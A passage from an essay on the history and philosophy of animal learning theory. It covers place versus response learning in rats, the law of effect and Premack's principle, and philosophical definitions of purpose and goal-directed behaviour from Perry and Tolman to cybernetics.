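Suppose that the sights around the room have a weight of 6, the sensations of turning a weight of 2, and everything else, which is no help to the rat, a weight of 2. If the food is always in the same place, the useful cues carry 6/10 of the total weight. If the food always follows a right turn, they carry only 2/10, so the turn rats will learn more slowly. If the experimenter then hangs plain curtains round the maze and reduces the weight of the sights to 1, the proportions become 1/5 for place and 2/5 for turn, and the turn rats should learn faster. Tolman's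 raised maze gave the rats a good view of the room, which helps to explain his result.

In the ordinary T-maze, with a fixed start, both kinds of cue are relevant. With the original weights, the proportion is 8/10, so the rat should learn faster than either group in the cross maze. But because both kinds are relevant, the experimenter can infer little from how quickly a rat learns the T-maze about whether it has learned a place or a turn.

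Later research seems to have gone in the same direction as Restle. Leising and Blaisdell, in *Associative Basis of Landmark Learning and Integration in Vertebrates*, say that recent work has mainly been about how different cues interact.

### One rat, two answers

Packard and McGaugh (1996) found that a single rat can learn both a place and a turn. They trained rats in a cross maze, always from the same start and with food always in the same arm. After a week of training, they tested each rat by starting it from the opposite side, and they repeated the test after another week. Shortly before each test, they injected lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences brain tissue, into the hippocampus of some rats and the caudate nucleus of others. The hippocampus is important for spatial memory, and the caudate nucleus is involved in habits. Control rats received salt water.

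When tested after one week, most of the control rats went to the place where they had found food. Rats with a silenced hippocampus showed no clear preference for either arm, and silencing the caudate nucleus made little difference. After two weeks, most of the control rats made the turn they had practised, even though it took them away from where they had found food. Silencing the hippocampus now made little difference, but rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the place where they had found food.

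The rats in the last result had had as much training as the controls, and presumably most of them would have made the practised turn without the anaesthetic. The anaesthetic cannot have taught them where the food was, so they must have kept what they had learned about the place even after the turn came to control their behaviour. So a T-maze rat that scores zero from the north may well have learned where the food is. The test shows what controls the rat's performance on that occasion, which may be only part of what the rat has learned.

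*Place versus response learning revisited* supports this conclusion with purely behavioural tests. Rats trained on a radial maze, which has arms running out from a centre, could use both a place and a turn to find food. When the experimenters rearranged the maze to test each separately, the well-trained rats showed strong learning of both.

### The "what is learned?" dispute

Some psychologists had already abandoned the question. In *"What Is Learned?": A Theoretical Blind Alley* (1952), Howard Kendler argued that terms like "habit" and "cognitive map" are shorthand for relations between how experimenters train an animal and what it then does. Anyone who asks whether the rat *really* learned a habit or a map is treating the shorthand as the name of a thing inside the rat. On Kendler's view, two theories that predict the same runs do not differ in substance.

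Kendler was probably right about much of the argument at the time. Tolman admitted that his theories had seldom allowed precise deductions, and it is hard to test whether a rat has a map if nobody has said what a rat with a map would do. But "it learned the turn" and "it learned the place" lead to different predictions when the rat is started from the north.

Donald Campbell built on this point in *Operational Delineation of "What Is Learned" via the Transposition Experiment* (1954). He proposed that experimenters train an animal in one arrangement, then change it so that the possible descriptions of the animal's response no longer apply to the same behaviour. They can then infer what the animal learned from which description still fits. Macfarlane's experiment and the test from the north both have this form.

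In a 1938 experiment by Delos Wickens, people rested a hand palm down, with a finger on an electrode, and learned to lift the finger when a tone warned of a shock. Wickens then turned the hand over, so that the same muscle contraction would press the finger against the electrode and moving it away required the opposing muscles. Most people moved the finger away. What they had learned was evidently better described as withdrawing the finger than as contracting a particular muscle.

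Campbell's proposal answers Kendler well because it gives the question some content without requiring anyone to look for a map inside the rat. Packard and McGaugh's results complicate the proposal, since the description that fits may change after another week of training or an injection. There may be no single thing the rat has learned. In *What is learned*, Burstein (1980) answered the question with "all kinds of things" and argued that it is fruitless to restrict what animals can learn to categories such as "stimuli" and "responses", which have nothing to do with how the nervous system works.

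### Guthrie and Horton's cats

A transposed test can also show that experimenters have misunderstood a response altogether. In *Cats in a puzzle box*, Guthrie and Horton (1938) filmed cats in a box with a transparent wall. When a cat pressed against an upright pole, a door opened and let it out to food. Each cat came to push the pole in its own stereotyped way.

By 1946, Guthrie could report on about eight hundred escapes by fifty to sixty cats. Some cats pawed the release or backed into it, and others rolled against it or fell on it from the top of the box. Soon after being put back in the box, a cat was very likely to repeat whatever it had done to get out. Photographs from widely separated trials showed a cat in the same posture at the moment of release. The successful act appeared suddenly and complete, sometimes on the first trial, and improved in only a few cases. Escape times fell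 because the cats gradually dropped the routines that did not get them out.

Guthrie thought his law predicted this, since a cat that has escaped has no chance to replace its last movement with another. He told a story about a psychologist's cat that caught its foot in the kitchen door at mealtime, limped around noisily, and then got its dinner. Afterwards, it limped whenever it came into the kitchen before a meal.

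In *Dr. Guthrie and Felis domesticus* (1979), Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard proposed a much simpler explanation, that the cats were greeting Guthrie and Horton, who had watched in full view of them. Cats greet people by rubbing against them, and a cat that can't reach the person may rub against something nearby. Moore and Stuttard put cats in a similar box with a rod, but rubbing the rod did not open a door or produce food. The cats rubbed against the rod in the stereotyped way that Guthrie and Horton had described, but only when they could see a person.

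*Cats and owners interact more with each other after a longer duration* lists head rubbing as a recognised greeting from kittens to their mothers, and says that adult cats also rub against each other. A cat that greets people this way would perform the whole movement the first time, repeat it whenever someone was watching, and have no reason to get better at it. Guthrie had taken these features as signs of learning in a single trial.

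Greeting may not explain all eight hundred escapes. A cat that fell on the release from the top of the box was probably not greeting anyone. Cats also vary in how much they rub. When later experimenters put four cats in a cage with a rod, only one rubbed the rod often, and two sat still in a corner. But Moore and Stuttard's explanation probably accounts for the stereotyped rubbing, the most striking part of the evidence.

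Guthrie and Horton could describe both the result, because the door opened, and the movements, because they had photographs. They could not learn from either that the cats were responding to the people outside the box. Finding that out required removing the people. Oddly, elsewhere in the same address, Guthrie did consider his own effect on his dog. He explained its habit of pawing at his foot partly by the sight of him and partly by a history of having its ears scratched, and he refused to accept as a fact that the dog did it "to get my attention".

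### Who chooses the result

Behaviourists can define a response by its result without attributing a goal to the animal. A closed switch is a physical event, and a report that the rat closed it passes Dennett's substitution test, as the count of correct runs did, so by that standard the report is not an intentional description. The result also need not be a success. An experimenter can keep counting presses after she has disconnected the feeder, or when every press gives the rat a shock.

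Grouping movements by their result is a good way to decide which ones count as the same response, but it doesn't explain why the experimenter counts one result and not another. When a rat presses a lever, the press has several physical effects. It closes a switch, makes a click, tilts a bar and moves a shadow on the wall. The experimenter counts switch closures because the switch works the feeder, so the choice reflects her purposes. If that were the only reason for the choice, the statement that the rat learned to press the lever would be partly about her.

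A rat's behaviour can show that the experimenter has chosen the wrong class of movements. J. J. Antonitis (1951) gave rats food for poking their noses anywhere along a slot 50 centimetres wide, but as training went on, the pokes became less varied in position. The class of movements that produced food was therefore wider than the class that food made more frequent. Charles Catania (1973), in *The Concept of the Operant in the Analysis of Behavior*, called the first class a descriptive operant and the second a functional operant.

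An experimenter can use an animal's own generalisation to decide which movements belong together. For example, she could give a rat food only when it presses a lever with its left paw, and check whether it also starts pressing more often with its nose. If the two kinds of press rise and fall together, she has a reason to count them as one response, and that reason doesn't depend on her interest in the feeder. She can also separate the results of a press, by silencing the click or hiding the shadow, and see which change disrupts the pressing. Neither test requires her to say what the rat wants.

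Her answer will be provisional, because she can only separate the results she thinks of, but this is true of most findings about causes. It may also change with training. With Packard and McGaugh's control rats, she would have reached one answer after a week of training and a different one after two.

Defining a response by its effect makes mistakes hard to classify. Suppose an experimenter counts a movement as a response only if it closes the switch behind a lever. If she replaces the lever with a dummy that has no switch and the rat presses it, then by her definition the rat has not responded, although it has done just what it did before. She can widen the class to include pressing anything that looks and feels like the lever. This definition still refers only to the features of objects and what the rat does near them, and it predicts what the rat will do with a third lever. A critic will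 say that the rat took the dummy for the lever and that she has only described its mistake from the outside, but the critic needs some further reason to call it a mistake.

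## What makes an outcome a reward

A critic who says that the rat took the dummy lever for the real one will probably add that it wanted food. Behaviourists can answer, without mentioning wants, that food has followed the rat's presses in the past and that food is a reinforcer. If this is enough to explain the pressing, psychologists don't need to say what the rat was pressing for.

### Thorndike's law of effect

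The idea goes back to Thorndike's "law of effect". When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with that situation, and the animal is more likely to repeat it when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. To show the importance of timing, Thorndike imagined four boxes that let a cat out one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after it turned a button. He expected the cat to learn the first box fastest and almost certainly never to learn the last.

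Thorndike rejected the popular doctrine that needing a certain behaviour helps to create it. In his view, a cat in a box does whatever its nature and its past have connected with being shut in, and its need to get out doesn't make it claw at the loop. If one of its responses happens to open the door, the connection between that response and being shut in grows stronger.

Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour rather than feeling. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal "does nothing to avoid, often doing such things as attain and preserve it". Observers can apply this definition by watching the animal, but it still seems to presuppose a goal, because an animal that does whatever will attain and preserve a state is adjusting its behaviour to reach an end. The phrase could instead cover any behaviour that happens to maintain the state, but that seems too broad, since a cat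 asleep against a door would then count as preserving the door's being shut.

Thorndike also suggested that satisfaction depends on the nerve cells. He proposed that a neurone keeps the connections that favour its own life processes and weakens the others, so that an animal's learning is "an instinct of its neurones". This would explain why an animal attains and preserves satisfying states without assuming that it has an aim, but he offered it as a provisional hypothesis and could not say what physical change strengthens a connection.

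### Is the law circular?

Skinner defined a reinforcer by its power to strengthen behaviour, without mentioning satisfaction. This avoids saying what the animal seeks, but appears to make the law of effect empty. If a reinforcer is whatever strengthens behaviour, then "the rat goes east because food reinforced going east" seems to mean only that something made the rat go east more often. The psychologist Leo Postman reported a mocking version of this charge against Thorndike: "The animal does what it does because it does it." Postman thought the charge was probably not entirely fair, but that the danger was real.

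In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, Meehl (1950) replied with a story about a Martian who has never had any needs, except perhaps a need to know things. The Martian watches a rat in a T-maze turn right about half the time at first and almost always by the end. To find the cause, he lists what happens after a right turn but not after a left one. The rat has twisted its body to the right. It is nearer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus. It is in a wooden box with knots in the wood, and it has found some sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and discovers that only the seeds make much difference, and only if the rat has not eaten recently.

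He now knows that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. This is not true by definition, because the dynamo could have been the cause instead. He then tries the seeds with lever pressing, chain pulling and marble rolling, and they strengthen those too. Meehl calls a reinforcer "trans-situational" if it strengthens every response that the animal can learn. His Weak Law of Effect says that all reinforcers are trans-situational, and his Strong Law says that all learned strengthening requires such a reinforcer.

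The Weak Law answers the charge of circularity because it lets the Martian use what he saw in the maze to predict what the seeds will do in a lever box. If the prediction succeeds, he can explain the rat's lever pressing by the seeds, much as a doctor explains a patient's symptoms by a bacillus known to cause them. The Strong Law is harder to test, and Meehl admits that it would be difficult to design an experiment that could refute it unless the law specifies amounts and times. In the latent learning experiments, for example, the big drop in errors did come after the rats found food.

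Meehl also concedes that even sophisticated theorists probably think faintly of pleasure when they talk about rewards. He says this is harmless as long as neither the definition nor the evidence for the law relies on it. The Martian can find out which events are reinforcers without knowing what it is like to want a seed.

### Running for water and drinking to run

The Weak Law turned out to be false as a general rule. Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, argued that nothing is a reinforcer in itself. On his view, reinforcers are opportunities to do something, such as eat, and the same opportunity can reinforce one behaviour but not another. One activity reinforces another if and only if the animal does the first at a higher rate than the second when both are freely available.

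Premack illustrated this with a single Cebus monkey. Left to itself in 90-minute sessions, the monkey opened a hinged door about 100 times and pressed a lever about 50 times. Premack then locked the door so that the monkey had to press the lever before each opening, and lever presses rose to about 120. When he reversed the arrangement and made the monkey open the door to unlock the lever, it opened the door only about 80 times. After he removed the door, the monkey pressed the lever 78 times in the first session, 56 times in the next, and then less often than it had originally.

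The monkey also pushed open the cover of an empty bin about 20 times a session. By Premack's principle, the lever should therefore reinforce pushing the bin cover, although it had failed to reinforce opening the door. If so, whether the lever is a reinforcer depends on which behaviour it is supposed to reinforce.

Premack later did the same with running and drinking in rats. He arranged conditions so that the rats ran in a wheel more than they drank at one time, and the reverse at another (Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner, 1967). Each time, the more probable activity reinforced the less probable one. He also gave first-grade children a pinball machine and a supply of chocolate, and found that playing could reinforce even eating in children who preferred to play.

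Premack's method gives behaviourists a better reply to the charge of circularity than Meehl's does. Meehl's Martian has to see the seeds strengthen at least one response before he can predict anything, whereas Premack could make his prediction by watching how the animal behaved when nothing depended on its behaviour.

### Response deprivation

There was still a problem with Premack's principle. He found that drinking did not reinforce running, even in thirsty rats, if the schedule let them run and drink in the same proportion as they did when free. In 1974 William Timberlake and James Allison proposed that reinforcement depends on this proportion and not on which activity is more probable. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, state the condition as

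I / C > O_i / O_c

Here I is the amount of the instrumental activity (what the animal has to do) that the schedule requires for an amount C of the contingent activity (what it then gets to do). O_i and O_c are the amounts of each that the animal does in a baseline session, when both are freely available. If the inequality holds, an animal that keeps doing its usual amount of the instrumental activity will get less than its usual amount of the contingent one. Timberlake and Allison called this response deprivation and predicted that it would make the animal do more of the instrumental activity.

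Suppose a rat runs for 10 minutes and drinks for 20 in a baseline session, a ratio of 10/20 = 0.5. The experimenter then requires 10 minutes of running for every 5 minutes of drinking, a ratio of 10/5 = 2. Since 2 is greater than 0.5, drinking should reinforce running. If the rat runs for its usual 10 minutes, it can drink for only 5, which is 15 minutes less than usual. It would have to run for 40 minutes to drink for its usual 20. In practice, it will probably run more than usual and drink less.

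Premack would make the same prediction, because drinking is the more probable activity. But if the experimenter offers 30 minutes of drinking for every 10 minutes of running, the required ratio is about 0.33, below 0.5, and the rat can drink as much as it likes without any extra running. Drinking should then not reinforce running, even though it is still more probable.

The experimenter can also make running the reward. If she requires 20 minutes of drinking for 5 minutes of running, the required ratio of drinking to running is 4, compared with 2 in the baseline. Running should then reinforce drinking, even though running is the less probable activity.

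Experiments support this prediction. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a study by Konarski and colleagues in which grade-school children did much more colouring than arithmetic when they could do either. When the experimenters then restricted arithmetic to less than its baseline level unless the children did extra colouring, the children coloured more to get more arithmetic. In another experiment, changing only the terms of the schedule, and not the rats' overall deprivation, determined whether eating reinforced running or running reinforced eating.

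These children had mostly ignored arithmetic when they were free to do it, so it would be odd to call it their goal. They could still have wanted a little of it, just as a person who eats one olive a day may go to some trouble to get it. The formula doesn't settle the matter, because it relates four measured quantities and doesn't explain why the children did as much arithmetic as they did. Researchers can therefore use it to predict reinforcement without identifying a goal.

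Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe the baseline as an equilibrium that the schedule disturbs, and reinforcement as a result of the animal's tendency to reduce the disturbance. This resembles how a thermostat works, and arguably describes the animal as pursuing a goal. If so, the goal is a balance between activities, such as 10 minutes of running and 20 of drinking, rather than the water that an onlooker would call the reward.

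### The pigs that stopped delivering coins

Most experimenters use food as a reinforcer and assume that a hungry animal is working to get it. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), Keller and Marian Breland described animals that seemed to do the opposite. The Brelands used Skinner's methods to train animals for zoos, fairs and television advertisements, and had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species.

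The Brelands taught pigs to pick up large wooden coins and carry them to a "piggy bank", usually giving them food after every four or five coins. The pigs learned quickly and at first carried the coins eagerly. But over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and one became so slow that it did not get enough to eat in a day. The problem got worse when the Brelands made the pigs hungrier, which suggests that too little hunger was not the cause.

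The Brelands taught a raccoon to put a single coin in a box, though it was reluctant to let go. When they required two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. Raccoons rub and wash their food and pigs root for it, and the Brelands' raccoons and pigs had begun to do the same to the coins. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift".

A defender of the law of effect could say that the food reinforced the rooting, since food did eventually follow. That argument is less convincing for some of the Brelands' chickens, which were supposed to peck plastic capsules off a slide. About a fifth of these chickens began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor. This never produced food, yet some of the chickens did it with more than half of the capsules.

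Meehl had anticipated part of the problem. He thought it would be almost impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room in return for food, because the cat would be too strongly inclined to eat the liver. But the pigs had been carrying their coins without trouble before they stopped. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) think such cases look more like Pavlovian conditioning than learning by the law of effect. Coins regularly came before food, and the pigs came to treat the coins as they would treat food, whether or not this helped them get any.

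The Brelands' evidence is informal. They selected their examples "more or less at random" from a great number of failures and gave few figures. Most of their animals cannot have behaved like this, or they could not have run a business. But the behaviour appeared in one pig after another, and a few clear cases are enough to show that an animal trained with food does not always do what would get it food.

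The pigs may still have had food as a goal. Someone who badly wants to sleep may keep looking at the clock, which delays sleep, and wanting sleep more may make the habit worse. The pigs may have wanted to eat but been unable to help rooting, or they may have come to root for its own sake. Either way, the experimenter cannot infer that a pig is rooting for food just because she trained it with food.

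### Tolman's objection

Tolman objected more generally that the law of effect could not explain why a rat now acts for an end it wants, although past rewards may help explain how it came to behave as it does. He thought the latent learning experiments supported this. If food only strengthened whatever came before it, the rats' first meal in the maze should have strengthened the wrong turns they had just made as well as the right ones.

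Behaviourists can account for some of this. As the Martian discovered, a reinforcer works only under certain conditions, such as after a number of hours without food. A theory that includes these conditions can predict that a sated rat will dawdle, even if its reward history is the same as a hungry rat's. Meehl and MacCorquodale explain latent learning in this way, with hunger multiplying small differences in habit.

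The behaviourist also has a good point about causes. If the experimenter removes the food overnight and the rat still runs east, the food it found on earlier days can explain the run, but food that is no longer there can't. Tolman can agree that the cause lies in the past. He can say that the earlier food left the rat with an expectation of food in the east, which it now acts on because it is hungry. He and the behaviourist would then disagree about whether the earlier food left the rat with that expectation or with a stronger tendency to go east. Experimenters can try to test this by making the food unattractive after training and seeing whether the rat still runs east.

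### Why Dennett wants to keep a law of effect

In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett (1975) thinks psychologists can't give up the law of effect and explain behaviour by expectations and wants at every level. Psychology is supposed to explain intelligence, so it must not assume something else intelligent to do so. If a rat finds its way because an intelligent navigator in its brain reads a map, psychologists still have to explain the navigator's intelligence.

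In the *Brainstorms* (1981) version of the essay, Dennett compares the law of effect with natural selection, which explains how birds came to have well-designed wings without supposing that anyone designed them. Under the law of effect, an animal makes more or less arbitrary responses, reinforcers make some more likely to recur, and the others die out. Nothing in the process has to know which responses are good. Natural selection can also explain why certain things reinforce behaviour. Some ancestral animals may have been born with a nervous system in which food strengthened behaviour, and others with one in which something useless or harmful did. The first kind would have left more descendants.

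Dennett thinks behaviourists failed to make the law of effect work. He complains that they explained away results that didn't fit by inventing reinforcers, such as the satisfaction of a curiosity drive in latent learning, often with no grounds except that the theory required them. The law as they understood it also applies only to behaviour the animal has already tried, but people and monkeys often seem to work out what to do without trying it first.

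Dennett's solution is to apply the same principle inside the animal. Suppose some animals are born with a part of the brain that reacts to possible actions before the animal performs them, and makes some of these actions more likely. In most of these animals it will favour the wrong actions or make no difference, but in a lucky few it will mostly favour actions that would work. Those few can learn faster and more safely than animals that have to try everything, so they will tend to survive. Dennett describes this "inner environment" purely in terms of causes and effects. He thinks it is appropriate to say that the animal has accurate maps, true beliefs or sound plans only when the inner environment works well.

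On this account, Tolman could say that the rat acts for an end it wants, and the behaviourist could explain how such a rat came to exist. But Dennett's argument is about what could have evolved, and he doesn't show that any particular animal learns this way.

It is also doubtful whether all learning needs a law of effect. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, points out that Pavlovian conditioning doesn't work by trial and error. The survey he draws on lists this kind of learning in many animals not known to learn from the consequences of their actions, including a nematode worm with only 302 neurons. Dennett could reply that the worm's ability to learn still came from a process of variation and selection, namely natural selection. But the worm's own learning would still be an exception to the law of effect.

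Dennett's requirement that an explanation of intelligence should not assume intelligence still stands. The law of effect meets this requirement, but explaining how an animal came to have a goal does not show that it has none. Natural selection produced the bird's wing without aiming at flight, but the wing is no less useful for flying.

### What the reinforcer leaves out

Psychologists can define and explain a good deal of learning in terms of reinforcers without mentioning a goal. They can find out, as the Martian did, that food has made a rat run east more often, and they can predict from the rat's free behaviour what else would have that effect. To this extent they have removed the goal rather than renamed it.

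But we can't identify a rat's current goal from what reinforced its behaviour in the past. Suppose two rats learned to run east in a T-maze with the same food. One still runs east to get the food, while the other has lost interest in it and runs east out of habit. Food reinforced both rats' runs, but a behaviourist who concludes that food is therefore the goal of both is wrong about the second rat.

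## Defining a goal by behaviour alone

The rat that runs east for food and the rat that runs east out of habit have the same history, so if behaviour can reveal a difference between their goals, it must be their present behaviour. An experimenter could move the food or block the corridor and watch what each rat does. If such tests are enough to define a goal, a definition of learning can presuppose a goal without presupposing anything a behaviourist would object to.

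### Perry and the thermostat

The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), asked how purpose could be recognised from the outside. He first rejected the idea that tending towards an end state is enough to give a process a purpose. Cooling water tends to freeze, but the process no more happens for the sake of the ice than for the sake of the lukewarm water that came earlier.

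A thermostat does more than this. If a draught takes three degrees from a house, the furnace puts three back, and if the draught takes five, the furnace puts back five. Perry wrote the pattern as

E + R = C

where E is the effect of the environment, R is the system's response and C is a constant result, in this case no change in temperature. A candle flame doesn't fit the pattern, although it regains its shape after a gust of wind. It recovers because the gust has stopped, and it does nothing to oppose the gust. Bird migration does fit, because a bird that sets off south at the first autumn chill offsets the whole winter by the whole journey.

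Perry didn't think it was nonsense to call such systems purposive, but he preferred to keep the word for something narrower. A thermostat lights the furnace because the temperature has dropped, not because lighting the furnace warms the house. If a builder reroutes the pipes so that the furnace heats only the garage, the thermostat in the cold hall will still keep the furnace burning all winter. But if an experimenter moves the food from the east arm of a T-maze to the west arm, a rat that is running for food will probably waste a few runs and then change its route. The rat's behaviour depends on its results. Perry called this kind of adjustment "plastic or modifiable" and discussed it in a 1918 article under the name "docility".

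### Tolman's two marks of purpose

In *Instinct and Purpose*, Tolman compared a human being to a slot machine that takes in pennies and gives out candy, and said he was interested in "how purpose works rather than in how it feels". He later argued, in 1925, that purpose is visible in what a rat does. The rat runs, sniffs and doubles back until it gets to the food, and a description that omits the "until" omits part of the behaviour.

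By 1932, Tolman recognised two marks of purpose, persistence and docility. Persistence means the animal keeps trying, in varied ways, until it reaches some end. Docility means it gets better at reaching that end through learning. A fly at a closed window may persist for an hour, but if its hundredth attempt is no better aimed than its first, it isn't docile. Tolman's standard was still not very demanding. A contemporary review of his book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* notes that experiments can show both marks even in the single-celled *Paramecium*.

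Ritchie credits Tolman as the first to recognise that psychologists had to open the concept of purpose to experiment. Perry had already set out to study purpose as "an objective phenomenon", but Tolman could test it in experiments with rats.

### Is the definition circular?

The experimenter takes the fact that the rat's runs have become better at reaching the food as evidence that the rat has learned, and Tolman takes the same fact as evidence that the food is the rat's goal. Each claim seems to be supported only by the other.

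Part of the circularity is in the definitions, and behaviourists can remove it by using De Houwer and colleagues' definition of learning, which doesn't mention success. An observer can then call behaviour docile relative to any outcome that comes sooner or more reliably because of learning. The same ten runs might be docile relative to reaching the food, reaching the east arm and getting out of the start box, and the observer needn't assume that any of these is the rat's goal.

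Improvement in an animal's behaviour is not enough to show what its goal is, because almost any lasting change in behaviour is an improvement at something. A rat that used to explore the whole maze and now runs straight to the dish has become better at reaching the dish, but also at keeping off the rest of the floor. If whatever its behaviour improves at counts as a goal, the rat has far too many goals.

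The experimenter can narrow them down by using some variations to choose a goal and others to test the choice. Suppose the test from the north has already shown that the rat didn't simply learn to turn right. She then moves the food to the west arm, and after a few runs the rat goes west, so it was not just heading for the east arm. She concludes that its goal is the food. This commits her to predictions about situations she hasn't tried. If she puts the food behind a simple latch, the rat should learn to open it. If she blocks the west arm and opens a longer way round, the rat should learn to take it. The rat could fail both tests, so her claim is not true by definition. Meehl's Martian gave the same answer to the charge that the law of effect is circular.

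But a failed prediction is hard to interpret. The rat may ignore the latch because it was never after the food, because it is no longer hungry, or because it can't work latches. Its behaviour also depends on what it can find out. If the experimenter secretly arranges for food to drop whenever the rat touches the north wall twice, the rat won't do so straight away, however much it is after food. The experimenter can only expect it to overcome obstacles that it can detect or learn about. To apply this restriction without referring to the rat's beliefs, she has to find out from other experiments what it can discriminate and how quickly it learns.

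Much current research leaves the choice of goal to the researcher. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, observe that computational theories of learning often take goals as given. Their review of experiments on people found that a person's goal affects what counts as a situation, an action or a reward. A researcher who assumes the wrong goal may therefore define these wrongly and still find a model that fits the data. Testing the model on new variations is a safeguard against this too.

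### Hull's derivation of striving

Tolman looked for persistence in behaviour, whereas Hull wanted to deduce it from the laws of association. Hull defined a goal as a reinforcing state of affairs towards which an animal's "intent" directs its behaviour. He used "intent" to mean a small physical reaction. Some parts of a rat's eating, such as biting, need food to be present, but others, such as salivating, can happen without it. Hull called a part of the second kind a fractional anticipatory goal reaction, written r_G. His Theorem X explains how this reaction comes to guide the rat. The steps are as follows, with salivation as the example.

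1. The rat is hungry while it eats, so hunger becomes a stimulus for eating, and therefore for salivating.
2. The rat is also hungry at the start of each run, so it begins to salivate there.
3. Salivating produces a sensation of its own, a wet mouth, which is then present throughout the run.
4. The run ends in food, so every step of it becomes associated with the wet mouth.
5. On later runs, the wet mouth helps to bring about the steps that lead to the food.

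Part of the act of eating has become one of the causes of getting food. Hull believed this was the physical basis of expectation, intent and purpose.

Theorem XII uses this result to derive striving. Suppose the rat has learned two routes from the same start to the same food and prefers the shorter one. The experimenter blocks the shorter route. The rat's tendency to take it weakens, but its tendency to take the longer route is still strong enough to act on, so it takes that route and reaches the food. Because the wet mouth has become associated with both routes, both count as "directed" at the same goal under Hull's definitions, and switching between them when frustrated counts as striving.

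Hull's deduction derives something that looks like persistence from habits, and he gives a physical definition for every purposive word in it. But it covers very little of what Tolman meant. The rat has already learned both routes, and Hull assumes that the second habit is strong enough to survive the failure of the first. His next theorem lets a rat transfer its stock of routes to a new place, but the rat must still have learned them somewhere. Neither theorem explains how a rat finds a detour it has never taken.

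The anticipatory reaction, r_G, also plays no part in producing the switch to the second route. Hull derives the switch from the strengths of the two habits alone, and adds r_G afterwards so that the switch will meet his definition of striving. A rat that had the same two habits but didn't salivate would take the same detour, but by Hull's definition it would not be striving unless some other part of the eating reaction accompanied its runs. So his definition depends on a reaction that an observer can't detect just by watching the runs, although she could try to measure it.

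The system does better as a source of predictions. Theorem VI implies that an animal may give up even though it has a response that would work, because the failure of one habit partly weakens others. Suppose a rat's habit needs a strength of 10 to produce behaviour. Its habit of taking a blocked route starts at 40, its habit of taking an open route starts at 15, and the open route loses 3 points for every 10 that the blocked one loses. When the blocked route has fallen to 10, the open one has fallen to 6, and the rat stops trying. If the open route had started at 25, it would have overtaken the blocked one at about 19, and the rat would have switched.

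Nobody had tested this when Hull presented it, which is why he thought it especially important. He admitted that choosing postulates because they yield the desired theorems is circular, but said the circularity disappears when a theorem correctly predicts something new. He and Tolman therefore needed the same kind of evidence, even though they defined a goal very differently.

### Torpedoes and feedback

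Hull also suggested building a machine that obeyed his six postulates. If it strove for goals, that would show that physical processes can produce such behaviour. During the Second World War, engineers had machines that pursued targets without any of Hull's associations. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used these machines to argue that purpose is a respectable scientific concept.

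"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, defined as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation" in time or space with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful by this definition, but a clock is not, because its movement is not directed towards any particular final condition, even though its maker had a purpose.

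Rosenblueth and colleagues had in mind negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the next movement. Suppose a torpedo points 20 degrees away from a ship, and each second it corrects half the error. The error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If it instead corrects by two and a half times the error, it swings to 30 degrees on the other side, then 45 degrees back, then 67.5, and it misses. Correcting by k times the error multiplies the error by (1 − k), so the error shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2. They noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

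Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions given by Rosenblueth and colleagues apply too easily. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. They also never explained "correlation", and in ordinary usage any two things that are related in some way are correlated. A plate that falls off a table therefore ends up correlated with the floor, and a clock that has run down ends up correlated with the wall, because each has a definite spatial relation to the other object.

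The requirement of feedback rules out these last two cases, since the plate doesn't use the floor's position to correct its fall. It doesn't rule out the thermostat, which Perry had considered and declined to call purposive. The definition is therefore far too broad for identifying what a learner wants, but it can still serve for describing goal-directed behaviour, which doesn't have to involve wants and fits a torpedo well enough. The torpedo still lacks docility, because one that overshoots will keep overshooting in the same way.

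### Plasticity and persistence

Later philosophers tried to describe the pattern of goal-directed behaviour more exactly. R. B. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity in 1953, and Ernest Nagel combined it with persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) summarises the two notions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it compensates to stay on course for the outcome. A falcon is usually both, since it can set out after a vole from anywhere in a field and changes direction when the vole does.

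Unlike Perry's, this plasticity doesn't require learning. The term "goal-directed" isn't settled either. Okasha distinguishes this mid-century debate from a more recent one among researchers who study animal minds, about whether non-human animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour at all.

A ball in a bowl is an awkward case for these definitions because it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. Nagel excluded it by requiring a goal-directed system to have several parts that respond to changes in one another, as a torpedo's rudder responds to its sound detector. That seems reasonable, but it means an observer who has seen only the ball's path can't tell whether it has a goal.

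Failure is a more serious problem, because definitions based on achieving an outcome don't obviously apply to a system that never achieves it, such as the torpedo that always overshoots. Tugby discusses a similar example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, a bird of prey that always misses slightly and wounds its victims without killing them, so that its record suggests its goal is to wound.

### The Holy Grail and the bowl of cream

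In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that people search for things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone. A knight seeking the Grail can't use signals from it to correct his course, and no knight has reached it from any starting point.

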